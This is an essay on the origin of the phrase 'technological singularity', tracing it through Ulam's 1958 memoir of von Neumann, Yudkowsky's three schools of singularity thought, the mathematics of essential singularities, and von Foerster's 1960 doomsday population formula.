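# Von Neumann, Ulam and the origin of the phrase "technological singularity"

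## The two mathematicians, the word and the dispute over its origin

A technological singularity is a supposed future point after which technology, usually machine intelligence, changes human life beyond prediction. Most people who know the phrase associate it with Silicon Valley, where a private institute called Singularity University opened in 2009. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived. Many accounts of the phrase begin with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer in San Diego, who used the word in a magazine column in 1983 and in a widely read paper ten years later.

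The word also appears in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the Princeton mathematician. Ulam mentions in passing a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In complex analysis, the calculus of functions of complex numbers, an essential singularity is an isolated point near which a function neither settles to a value nor simply goes to infinity. Why this term appeared in a remark about human history, and whether the remark has much to do with what people now mean by "the singularity", depend partly on who the two men were.

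John von Neumann was the eldest of three boys in a banker's family in Budapest. A schoolteacher told his father that ordinary mathematics lessons would waste the boy's time, so private tutors taught him instead, and he wrote his first research paper before he turned eighteen. By his mid-twenties mathematicians everywhere knew his work in set theory, algebra and quantum theory. He left Germany partly because professorships were scarce: he expected three openings in three years, while some forty junior lecturers were counting on getting one. He first lectured at Princeton University in 1930, and in 1933 the Institute for Advanced Study, a research institute in the same town, made him the youngest professor on its permanent faculty. His interest in computing machines grew out of his war work. Late in 1943 Robert Oppenheimer asked him to come as a consultant to Los Alamos, the secret laboratory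 in New Mexico that built the atomic bomb, where the equations for an imploding sphere of metal were too hard to solve by hand. In 1944 and 1945 he worked out how to translate a mathematical procedure into coded instructions for an electronic computer, and he later supervised the construction of such a machine at the Institute. He joined the United States Atomic Energy Commission in October 1954. Doctors found the first signs of a fatal illness the following summer, and he died on 8 February 1957, aged 53. Ulam reports that von Neumann believed strongly that nuclear energy would change human society more than any earlier technological discovery, so any talk of runaway technology with him was not necessarily about computers.

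Stanislaw Ulam was a student in Lwów, then a Polish city, when von Neumann came there for a congress in 1927 with a reputation as a youthful genius. They became friends, for twenty-five years by Ulam's count, and Ulam first visited America at the end of 1935 at von Neumann's invitation. At wartime Los Alamos, Ulam was astonished to find something more like a group of mathematicians speculating late into the night than a team of engineers with a job to finish. There and afterwards, the two men developed what is now called the Monte Carlo method, which replaces an intractable calculation with random trials. For example, to estimate the volume of an awkward region inside a cube, a computer picks random points in the cube and counts the fraction that land in the region. They also planned calculations for the hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann once remarked that one of these would probably take more steps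 of arithmetic than the human race had performed in all its history, but the two then realised that every few years the world's schoolchildren did more multiplications than the calculation would need. Ulam's memoir recounts many such conversations between pages of technical survey. The journal's editors received it on 8 February 1958, exactly a year after von Neumann's death.

### Three claims under one name

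A prediction of "the singularity" can mean any of several things. The usual classification comes from a 2007 essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, published with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded as the Singularity Institute. He distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that technological progress keeps getting faster, whatever drives it. People tend to expect the coming decades to bring about as much change as they have already lived through, which on this view is too little, because each technology helps to produce the next. The strong claim adds that progress follows a smooth curve, typically an exponential one, from which a forecaster can read dates. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and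 that a machine as capable as a person needs a thousand times what a dollar buys today. A thousand is roughly ten doublings, so a dollar will buy enough in about twenty years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasons this way from trends such as Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, also gives Kurzweil as the example, and illustrates the idea with the observation that the last 200 years saw more technological revolutions than the 20,000 before them. However, an exponential curve grows by the same factor in every equal period, so no point on it is special, and the predicted date depends on the threshold the forecaster has chosen.

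A *prediction horizon* is the claim that people now cannot foresee the future beyond some point. It concerns what people can know, and only indirectly how fast anything changes. Yudkowsky calls this school the Event Horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, which no signal from inside can cross. In his version, human brains have produced all social and technological progress for the last hundred thousand years. Once technology improves on those brains, through artificial intelligence or through devices that link brains to computers, the future will differ in kind from anything in most science fiction. The strong claim is that nobody can foresee any of it, because you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do. Similarly, to know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would move, you would have to play at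 its level.

Yudkowsky cites Vinge as an example of an advocate. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that, from the human point of view, the change would be "a throwing away of all the previous rules".

The chess case does not fully support the strong claim. A spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still reasonably expect it to win, so it is possible to know something about the outcome without knowing the steps. A horizon also need not involve superhuman minds. Someone in the 1950s might have thought that hydrogen bombs had already made the next century impossible to foresee. In texts from that period, it is safer to read the term in its wider sense, as a limit to foresight from any cause.

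I. J. Good, a British statistician, made the *intelligence explosion* argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better at it than people would design still better machines, which would do the same. Yudkowsky, who lists himself next to Good among the advocates, says the strong version depends on each improvement in intelligence triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If that average is *r*, one improvement leads to *r* more in the next round, *r*² in the round after that, and so on. If *r* is 0.9, the series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten improvements, and growth dies out. If *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces about 117 improvements, and growth continues until it meets some physical limit.

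Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, in which each splitting atom sets off, on average, more than one other. People at Los Alamos would have understood the comparison immediately, because the exponential growth in the number of neutrons was one of the problems they had to solve to build the bomb. Physicists could measure how neutrons multiply in uranium, but Good's argument does not by itself give the corresponding number, *r*, for machine design, where each step might be harder than the last. Much of the later debate is in effect about whether *r* is above or below one.

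A person can easily hold one of these claims without the others. Progress could speed up for centuries through steam, electricity and medicine without any machine ever designing another, and a self-improving machine could appear after fifty years of stagnation. Yudkowsky thought that the core claims support each other but that the strong claims tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the computers of 2099 is claiming to see over the prediction horizon. He is also assuming that chips will keep improving at the pace of human engineers, although under an intelligence explosion the engineers would by then be machines working at the speed of transistors. The other two strong claims also conflict, because predicting that machine intelligence will climb until it hits the limits of physics means saying something fairly definite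 about a future that the horizon is supposed to hide. Yudkowsky complained of people who mash the schools together into "Singularity paste".

He was sorting as a partisan of one school, and other classifications are possible. He himself mentions an older definition from the Extropians, a circle of futurists with a strong following in California, who used "singularity" for the moment when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He rejected it because a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, and a definition alone doesn't supply them. This requirement is fair, and it is particularly relevant to Ulam's memoir, since a single sentence of recollection may contain a striking word but no argument. For each text in the history of the word, we therefore need to find out which of the three claims its author made, if any.

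Yudkowsky wrote at the end of his essay that the original meaning of "singularity" was the horizon thesis of Vinge, "who coined the word". Vinge makes a narrower claim in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his writings, where he describes a column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". By 1983, Ulam's sentence had been in print for about twenty-five years.

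### Why the origin matters

Those twenty-five years matter mainly because critics of the singularity have put so much emphasis on where the idea came from. Several of them make what philosophers call a genealogical argument, which judges an idea, or explains its appeal, by its origins. Two labels recur in this criticism.

The *Californian ideology* is the older of them. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron gave this name in 1995 to an outlook they found among the writers, hackers, capitalists and artists of the American West Coast. It combined hippie counterculture and free-market politics through a faith in the liberating power of technology. They objected that people who shared this outlook ignored the public money that had paid for computers and the internet, as well as the poverty and racial division around them.

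The acronym *TESCREAL* dates from 2023. DAIR, the research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, says on its page *TESCREAL* that she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it for seven movements they treat as one bundle: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their summary on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the bundle supplies much of the motive for building artificial general intelligence (machines with the full range of human mental abilities) and that its values go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

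Among the seven named groups, transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which argues against the label, lists mathematical skills to rival John von Neumann's among these enhancements. The Extropians were an early transhumanist circle with libertarian politics. Modern Cosmists look forward to humanity spreading through space and merging with its machines. The Rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future.

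*Singularitarianism* is the belief that a technological singularity is coming and that people should help it go well. According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, Mark Plus coined the term and Yudkowsky then gave it a more specific meaning. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he reserved it for people who think it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence and who work to do so. Someone who is convinced by Good's argument but tries to prevent the outcome it describes is therefore not a singularitarian.

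If the word, and perhaps part of the idea, came from two Central European mathematicians with careers in Princeton and Los Alamos, some histories that begin with Vinge may need only a new opening. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces its older roots to eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. That dating could still be right, because a movement can be younger than a word its members use. The earlier origin is a bigger problem for a critic who explains the idea by the place it came from, since a different birthplace calls for a different explanation. How big a problem depends on how much of the later idea was already present in 1958, and the evidence for that begins with one sentence of Ulam's.

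## Ulam's 1958 memoir and the sentence about a singularity

The sentence is at the bottom of the fifth page of Ulam's memoir, which ran to 49 pages in the May 1958 *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam has already covered his friend's schooling and career, and is describing his delight in gossip, his caution in judging colleagues and his skill at chairing committees. He mentions one conversation, on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live. These give "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in the history of "the race", meaning the human race, beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam adds no explanation, and his next paragraph is about von Neumann's sense of humour.

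People now make three claims under the name of the singularity, and Ulam's sentence plainly contains one of them, accelerating change. Its final clause comes close to a second, the prediction horizon, but it concerns what can go on happening, not what anyone can foresee. A reader gets from one to the other only by reading "singularity" as a mathematical term, as most readers of that journal would have done. The sentence does not mention machines, so it does not contain the third claim, Good's intelligence explosion. When the bookseller Ptak quotes it, he explains the singularity as the point where artificial intelligence creates a race of super-intelligent, artificially enhanced people, which nobody could have got from the page in 1958.

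The sentence is also more guarded than its reputation suggests. Ulam writes that progress has the *appearance* of approaching a singularity, and a curve can look that way and then level off. He also doesn't indicate whether human affairs "as we know them" might give way to something better, something worse, or nothing at all.

### From draft to print

Because so much depends on a few words, it helps to have an earlier version of the memoir. The archives of the Institute for Advanced Study hold a typescript, along with the letters that Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) exchanged about the memoir. On 30 December 1957 Ulam wrote from Los Alamos to Robert Oppenheimer, then the Institute's director, that he was sending a first draft. The American Mathematical Society had asked for the article and he had a deadline, so the draft was "written in haste" and still uncorrected, although there would be time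 to make changes. He asked for comments, "especially what to omit or add". Oppenheimer answered on 9 January that Ulam had done "a completely beautiful job". He liked how the draft alternated between the intimate and the formal, and he would not change a word.

The singularity sentence is on the eighth page of the typescript, in the same words as in print. Ulam did change other things nearby. In the draft, he wrote that von Neumann admired certain mathematicians for their powers of "divination" of new truths, and in print he changed the word to "intuition". He also wrote in the draft that the Institute of the 1930s had quite possibly held "the greatest concentration of brains" in mathematics and physics anywhere, but in print he called it one of the greatest. He moved a remark about the mathematicians who had influenced von Neumann, and on the page after the singularity sentence he added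 a story about a drive past Civil War battlefields. He evidently revised these pages with some care and kept the sentence, so its wording is not a slip that he would have corrected given more time.

Ulam's letter implies that the *Bulletin* wanted the article by about the end of December 1957, but the editors gave the date of receipt as the February anniversary of von Neumann's death. The corrected version may have arrived that day, or somebody may have chosen the date as a tribute. In either case, Ulam had written the sentence by the end of 1957, less than eleven months after von Neumann died, and the *Bulletin* published it in 1958.

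Oppenheimer's approval does little to confirm the conversation. He had known von Neumann at Los Alamos and at the Institute, and Ulam had invited him to suggest cuts, so he presumably found nothing badly out of character. But people don't usually check the facts in an obituary when they thank a friend for it, and Oppenheimer did not write that he had heard the remark or anything like it.

### Von Neumann's word or Ulam's

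Ulam does not say when or where the conversation took place or who took part, and he names no other witness. The sentence comes in a series of recollections that begins with von Neumann's "conversations with friends", so the speakers presumably included von Neumann and Ulam.

The sentence has no quotation marks either, although Ulam uses them freely elsewhere. The sentence immediately before it quotes von Neumann on the future of science. The next page has him smiling at the discovery that "modern mathematics can be applied after all", and a much later passage quotes his remark on the length of the hydrogen-bomb calculation. Ulam quoted von Neumann when he thought he remembered his words, but here he reports only what a conversation "centered on". He then switches to the present tense, writing that progress "gives" the appearance of approaching a singularity. "Gave" or "seemed to him to give"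 would be a more natural way to report von Neumann's opinion. The tense may be carelessness, since Ulam wrote the piece in a hurry and his first language was Polish, but the clause reads like something Ulam himself believed.

Much of the phrasing is typical of Ulam. "History of the race" appears again thirty-four pages later, in his own account of what von Neumann expected from nuclear energy. "Human affairs" also appears in *Vita*, a selection from Ulam's autobiographical writing that the magazine *Los Alamos Science* printed in 1987, where he marvels that "a few scribbles on a blackboard" could change the course of human affairs.

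The best argument that the words "essential singularity" were von Neumann's comes from Ulam's paragraph on his humour. Ulam recalls that, among scientists, von Neumann would make illuminating and often ironical comments on "historical or social phenomena with a mathematician's formulation", which often only mathematicians could appreciate. An essential singularity in human history fits this description so well that the phrase may have reminded Ulam of von Neumann's humour. If so, the remark was partly a joke. Whoever chose the term, the topic of the conversation was von Neumann's own. He had already written of an accelerating industrial revolution in *Can We Survive Technology?*, a magazine essay of 1955.

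But Ulam had the same habit of speech. He describes von Neumann walking "in small steps with considerable random acceleration", and a page after the singularity he uses another metaphor from the same branch of mathematics. He writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", the procedure for extending a function beyond the region where you already know it. The draft that Oppenheimer and Ulam discussed has "analytic prolongation" instead, a literal translation of the French and Polish terms. Ulam seems to have come up with this comparison himself as he wrote, and to have corrected the English afterwards. In the typescript it comes less than a page after "essential singularity", so he could easily have been thinking in terms of complex analysis when he wrote both.

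The evidence does not show whether the wording is Ulam's or von Neumann's. The sentence is accurately attributed to Ulam, reporting a conversation with von Neumann, but later writers have tended to attribute it more directly to von Neumann. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge writes that Ulam paraphrased von Neumann "as saying" the sentence, which attributes the whole opinion to von Neumann. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points out that a *Forbes* article printed it as von Neumann's own words from 1958, a year after his death.

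Even if the term was von Neumann's, it was a remark made in conversation, and Ulam gave a reason for not relying too heavily on what his friend said in conversation. In January 1974, he reminisced about von Neumann in Florida with Gian-Carlo Rota, a younger mathematician who had partly taken von Neumann's place in Ulam's life. "He tended to tell people what they wanted to hear", Ulam recalls in the transcript, *Ulam and Rota discuss von Neumann*. Ulam was the sort of person who might have wanted to hear about a singularity, since he writes in *Vita* that the changes in science during his lifetime sometimes made him feel that he was still thirteen and had fallen asleep over Jules Verne or H. G. Wells.

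### The passages around it

In Ulam's memoir, the sentence about a singularity follows a worry about mathematics. Ulam writes that von Neumann knew mathematicians judge their work partly by aesthetic standards, and that he once expressed a fear that civilisation might come to value abstract science less. People's interests could change, and "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The conversation about technology follows in the same paragraph, with no connecting word. Most people see the sentence on its own, where it looks like a forecast about technology.

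If Ulam put the two recollections together for a reason, it was probably that both concern a possible end to what people like him cared about. "Human affairs, as we know them" would then include proving theorems for their beauty, and the break in history would be partly a change of values. Rising computing power alone would not cause such a break, and no graph would show its date. But the two sentences may be next to each other only because Ulam was in a hurry and wrote down memories as they came to him. The paragraph has no other obvious plan.

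The remarks about forecasting, on the next page, bear on the sentence in a different way. Von Neumann's main interest after science was history. He knew all the anecdotes in Gibbon's *Decline and Fall*, and on a trip to a mathematical meeting at Duke University he astonished his companions with the smallest details of the Civil War battles fought along the route. He made forecasts by extrapolating from this knowledge. In mathematics, if you know an analytic function on a small region, there is at most one way to extend it analytically to a larger connected region around it. A forecaster who works by "analytic continuation" therefore assumes that the past, known in enough detail, determines the future.

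Ulam wrote that the method worked very well for a time, and that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events that led to the Second World War, and about military events during it, were "amazingly correct". The method failed after 1945, when von Neumann thought an almost immediate calamity was extremely likely and none came. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too exclusively rational a view of historical events, perhaps because of an "over-formalized game theory approach". Von Neumann had founded game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice.

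Ulam doesn't connect the metaphor of continuation with that of the singularity, though the two are related. Continuation extends a function outward from what is known, and a singularity is a point that it cannot reach, so a man who forecast by continuation would have had good reason to notice a singularity. Ulam presents the continuation as a success with one large failure and the singularity as the subject of a conversation. He never suggests that von Neumann stopped forecasting because he saw a singularity ahead.

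The failed forecast matters more for what "could not continue" might have meant. Ulam does not specify the calamity, but another world war is the obvious candidate. According to Literary Hub's *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr. Strangelove*, von Neumann was for a while enthusiastic about a preemptive war against the Soviet Union, and he was keenly aware that his own work might contribute to humanity's undoing. In Ulam and Rota, Ulam recalls that after the war von Neumann favoured a Pax Americana, a peace that American power would impose on the world. If the conversation took place in the late 1940s, the singularity may have been a mathematician's way of talking about the next war. But Ulam names a gradual and general cause, the acceleration of technology, together with changes in the mode of human life. Two people who feared a war in the next few years would hardly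 have needed to mention those changes.

Judging by the memoir alone, nuclear energy is the best candidate for a single technology behind the remark. Ulam describes it in the strongest terms. He writes that von Neumann believed the "technological revolution" begun by its release would outdo every earlier discovery, particularly in its effect on the development of science. Von Neumann, who rarely boasted of his lucky guesses, also told Ulam that as a very young man he had expected nuclear energy to become available and "change the order of human activities" within his lifetime. This is the closest the memoir comes to the content of the singularity sentence, although it describes a new order of human activities rather than the end of the known one. The memoir also connects nuclear power with climate control, and cites the 1955 essay only on that point.

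Ulam is much more restrained about computers. He expects them to transform parts of mathematics, but he calls the field new and thinks it "risky to make prophesies". He counts the theory of automata, an unfinished general theory of computing machines and organisms, among von Neumann's most fertile ideas. He hopes it will lead to a mathematical description, at first extremely simplified, of how an organism and its nervous system work, but he doesn't predict a machine that would outdo its makers.

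Ulam also recalls in *Vita* that their usual conversations were about either mathematics or automata. They had discussed automata sporadically before the war, and did so often between the war and von Neumann's illness. *Adventures of a Mathematician*, a 2021 article in the Institute for Advanced Study's newsletter, describes a meeting on a bench in Central Park in New York. Von Neumann told Ulam the secret news that the first test of the hydrogen-bomb design Ulam had helped to invent had just yielded 10.2 megatons. After that conversation Ulam's ideas about cellular automata took shape. These are grids of simple cells, each of which changes state by a rule that depends on its neighbours, and von Neumann would use them in his theory of machines that reproduce. Because the two friends could discuss both bombs and automata in one conversation, the phrase "progress of technology" may well have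 meant technology in general.

### The missing date and the other witnesses

The conversation must have taken place between 1935, when the two men met, and von Neumann's death in February 1957. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* suggests a date in the 1950s, introducing the conversation with the comment that very few people saw the singularity coming in that decade. That date may be right, since a late conversation would have been fresher in Ulam's mind and the 1955 essay has a similar theme. But the 1950s are also when Ulam published the remark, and his memoir includes stories from every decade of the friendship.

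The place is just as uncertain. *Vita* mentions car trips in the late 1930s, when Ulam was at Harvard and the two talked without interruption about everything from mathematics to literature. One afternoon in 1954, they spent two hours in Frijoles Canyon, near Los Alamos, while von Neumann worried aloud about whether to join the Atomic Energy Commission. Ulam also taught in Wisconsin and lived in Los Angeles for much of the academic year after the war, so nobody can strictly rule out even California. "Princeton and Los Alamos origin" is therefore a reasonable description of the world in which the two men worked, but it does not locate the conversation.

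Ulam lived until 1984 and had several occasions to return to the subject. Ulam (1991), in *Adventures of a mathematician*, a later edition of his 1976 autobiography, mentions that he had once undertaken to write a book about von Neumann's scientific life. The extracts in *Vita*, some of which match the autobiography word for word, include many conversations with von Neumann but none about a singularity. This is poor evidence about the autobiography as a whole, because the extracts are a small part of what Ulam wrote about himself. The University of California Press edition has a chapter called "The Death of Two Pioneers" and ends with one called "Random Reflections".

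The singularity is also missing from the reminiscences of Ulam and Rota, where one might have expected it. Rota complains twice that he still has no picture of von Neumann's personality, and Ulam responds with details about food, jokes, clothes, politics and a stutter. Ulam also regrets that his friend did not live to see how computers had "revolutionised everything". By 1974, then, he was describing computers in the kind of language he had used only for nuclear energy in the memoir, but he still did not mention the singularity. Perhaps his conversation with von Neumann about it had never meant as much to him as it does to later readers.

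The same reminiscences give reason to doubt Ulam's memory for dates. He says there that the president set up von Neumann's missile committee after Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik flew in October 1957, nearly eight months after von Neumann died, and Ulam's own memoir has von Neumann chairing the committee in 1954. The memoir is more reliable because Ulam wrote it so soon after the death. His closeness to von Neumann also supports it, as he told Rota that he didn't think von Neumann had known anybody more intimately. Still, if Ulam had given a year for the conversation later in life, it would have needed checking.

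Ulam's is the only known account of the conversation. The closest support from another witness is Klára von Neumann's recollection of a different conversation. Physics World's *Brilliant polymath, troubled person* relates that Klára, von Neumann's second wife and one of the first programmers of electronic computers, began a memoir after his death but never finished it. She recalled that he woke one night early in 1945 and told her that he and his colleagues were creating "a monster whose influence is going to change history", if any history was left. He also thought it impossible not to finish the work. The work was the atomic bomb and the computing that went with it, and by her account the computers frightened him more.

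Her story makes it easier to believe that von Neumann could talk about technology as a break in human history, and at least ten years before his essay on the subject. It also counts against linking all such talk to nuclear energy, as a reader of the memoir alone might do. But she too was writing from memory, after the hydrogen bomb and the spread of computers had given his words a significance they may not have had at the time. She also remembered him calling it a monster, rather than using a term from complex analysis such as "singularity".

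## What a singularity is in mathematics, and the 1960 doomsday equation

The exact meaning of "essential singularity" depends on a few ideas from complex analysis. A complex number has the form x + iy, where i is the square root of −1, and you can picture it as the point (x, y) on a plane. A function is analytic in a region if it has a derivative at every point there. A singularity is a point where an otherwise analytic function fails to be analytic, usually because its formula gives no value. It is isolated if the function is analytic everywhere else in some disc around it. Being analytic is such a strict condition that isolated singularities come in only three kinds.

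### Removable singularities, poles and essential singularities

A removable singularity is a point where a function can be made analytic by giving it a suitable value. The formula (sin z)/z gives 0/0 at z = 0, which is undefined, but its values approach 1 as z approaches zero. It is 0.9983 at z = 0.1 and 0.99998 at z = 0.01. If you define the value at zero to be 1, the function is analytic there.

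At a pole, the function goes to infinity. The standard example is 1/z, whose size is 100 at a distance of 0.01 from zero and 1,000 at a distance of 0.001, in every direction. The rate of this rapid growth can be predicted from the function's behavior near the pole, because its reciprocal is z, which passes smoothly through zero.

The function e^(1/z) has an essential singularity at zero, and its behavior near zero depends strongly on the direction of approach. Along the positive real numbers it grows without bound, and at z = 0.1 it is already e^10, or about 22,000. Along the negative real numbers it shrinks toward zero, and at z = −0.1 it is about 0.000045. Along the imaginary axis its absolute value is always 1, and its value moves around the unit circle faster and faster as z approaches zero.

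The Casorati–Weierstrass theorem states that in any disc around an essential singularity, however small, the function comes as close as you like to every complex number. Picard's great theorem is stronger. It states that in any such disc the function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception. For e^(1/z), the exception is zero. The function takes the value 5, for example, at points about 0.15 and 0.0016 from the singularity, and at infinitely many points closer still.

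Analytic continuation, the procedure to which Ulam compared von Neumann's forecasting, extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. The sum 1 + z + z² + z³ + … adds up to a definite number only when z is less than 1 away from the origin. Inside that disc it equals 1/(1 − z), which has a value everywhere except at z = 1. At z = −1, the running totals of the sum alternate between 1 and 0, while the fraction equals one half. The fraction therefore continues the function outside the disc. Without such a formula, mathematicians work disc by disc. They compute a power series from the function's derivatives at one point, and this series is valid in a disc that reaches at least to the nearest singularity. Then they move to a new point near the edge of the disc, compute a new series there, and repeat. The chain of discs can go around a singularity such as the one at z = 1.

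### How well the metaphor fits

An essential singularity suits the idea of an unpredictable future because a tiny error in z near it can greatly change the function's value. At z = 0.01i, an error of only 0.0001 in z changes e^(1/z) by about as much as the size of the function, and the sensitivity increases closer to z = 0. Near such a point, a forecaster who knew the law of history exactly but the date only approximately could not make a useful prediction.

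The theorems of Casorati, Weierstrass and Picard describe how a function behaves at complex values all around the singularity, but time runs along a single line. If t is time, with the singularity at t = 0 and the past negative, e^(1/t) falls smoothly towards zero as the singularity approaches. If the pace of change in human history followed this curve, it would slow steadily right up to the end. The approach to an essential singularity therefore need not look like acceleration, although some functions that have one, such as sin(1/t), do swing wildly along the real line.

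"Could not continue" fits even less well. The only singularity of e^(1/z) is at zero, so you can go around it from −1 to 1 along a half-circle, and the function stays analytic throughout. A better mathematical term for an impassable barrier is "natural boundary". For example, the sum z + z² + z⁴ + z⁸ + … has singularities packed so densely around the circle of radius 1 that no chain of discs can cross it. History has no second dimension in which to make a detour, but that would make any singularity a barrier, so it gives no reason to choose an essential one.

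The natural mathematical term for progress that accelerates without limit is "pole". Whoever chose "essential" may have been thinking of how wildly a function behaves near an essential singularity, or may just have meant "fundamental", so it would be unwise to read much into the adjective. The noun "singularity" is more useful, because some laws of growth do lead to a singularity at a date that can be calculated.

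### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

Exponential growth has no singularity because it stays finite on every date. If a quantity x grows in proportion to itself, so that dx/dt = kx, with x = 1 at the start and k = 0.02 a year, it reaches about 2.7 after 50 years, 7.4 after a century and 22,000 after five centuries. Moore's law, with its fixed doubling time, is an example of exponential growth.

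The outcome changes if growth is proportional to the square of x, because the percentage rate of growth then rises as x does. The equation is dx/dt = kx², and the easiest way to solve it is to look at 1/x, whose rate of change is −k. With the same starting value and the same k, 1/x begins at 1 and falls by 0.02 every year, so it reaches zero after 50 years. Therefore

x = 1/(1 − 0.02t),

which is 2 at year 25, 10 at year 45, 100 halfway through year 50, and infinite at the end of that year. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into half a century.

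A finite-time singularity is a date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value. If t is allowed to be a complex number, this one is a pole, and the formula still gives values beyond it, such as x = −5 at year 60. A negative value is meaningless when x is a number of people or machines, so a finite-time singularity is mainly a date by which the formula must have stopped describing its subject. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, draws the same contrast between the exponential curve and this one, which he calls hyperbolic because of its shape.

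Growth proportional to any power of x above 1, not only the square, leads to a singularity at a finite date. If x starts at 1 and grows at a rate of k times x raised to the power 1 + p, the singularity comes after 1/(pk) years. With k = 0.02 and p = 0.1, that is 500 years. A slight but persistent tendency for percentage growth to rise with size is therefore enough. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois reported that the human population had shown a strong tendency of this kind for two thousand years.

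### A formula for the human population

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot worked in the university's department of electrical engineering. Von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He had also trained as a magician (MacEachern, *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, 2026). On 4 November 1960 the journal *Science* published their article "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

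Von Foerster and his colleagues began with the ordinary equation for population growth, which multiplies the number of individuals, N, by the "productivity" of each one (its birth rate minus its death rate). Constant productivity gives exponential growth. Demographers usually assumed that crowding lowers productivity, which produces an S-shaped curve that levels off. This works reasonably well for fruit flies in milk bottles, but von Foerster and his colleagues thought it might be wrong for people. In terms of von Neumann's game theory, they argued, creatures that cannot communicate are playing against each other, so every new arrival makes things worse. Communication allows creatures to form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a two-person game against nature. On this view, more people means better technology and a safer life, so productivity rises with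 N.

They assumed that it rises as some power of N and left the data to determine the power. If productivity is simply proportional to N, the result is the squared equation again. For data they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to have been copied from one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

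where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a pole. The typical deviation of the estimates from the curve was about 7 per cent.

The decimal .87 falls within a day or so of 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke, and pointed out that the 1960 article gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. By that margin, the singularity could as well have come in 2022 or 2032.

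In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising that number to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The same calculation for other years gives the following figures, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

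For more than thirty years, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted, so a mathematician reading *Science* in 1975 or 1987 had some reason to take the forecast seriously. The follow-up articles listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* include "Is Doomsday on Target?" from 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" from 1987. Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date.

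### Objections to the formula

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the article in 1961, and von Foerster defended it vigorously. His papers, MacEachern found, show that he wrote a withering reply to one letter, learned at the last moment that its author had been joking, and had to rewrite the reply before it went to press. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) reports that demographers have, over the years, disliked the article's exotic prediction, its suspicious simplicity, and the lack of a model to support the curve.

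The complaint about the model is only partly fair, since the article did have an argument about communication and coalitions. But its only test of that argument was the curve's fit to 24 points, and other mechanisms lead to much the same curve, so a good fit can't show which explanation is right. Lehman, Loberg and colleagues (2021), in *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, derive runaway growth from farming. Crops and livestock feed people, who in turn protect and multiply the crops and livestock, and this loop has a finite-time singularity too. They also describe a model of Cohen's in which the number of people the earth can support rises faster than the population.

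Colin Keay, a physicist in New Zealand, raised a more basic difficulty in a newspaper article of October 1961, *Future Of The Human Race*. He noted that the theory ignored the fifteen to twenty years between a person's birth and the birth of that person's children. He thought this would slightly postpone the date, but it actually rules out the singularity. By the end of 2024 the formula requires growth of 50 per cent a year, so even if nobody died, every female, from newborns to great-grandmothers, would have to bear a child annually. If there is any limit on births per person per year, the population can grow at most exponentially, so it never becomes infinite.

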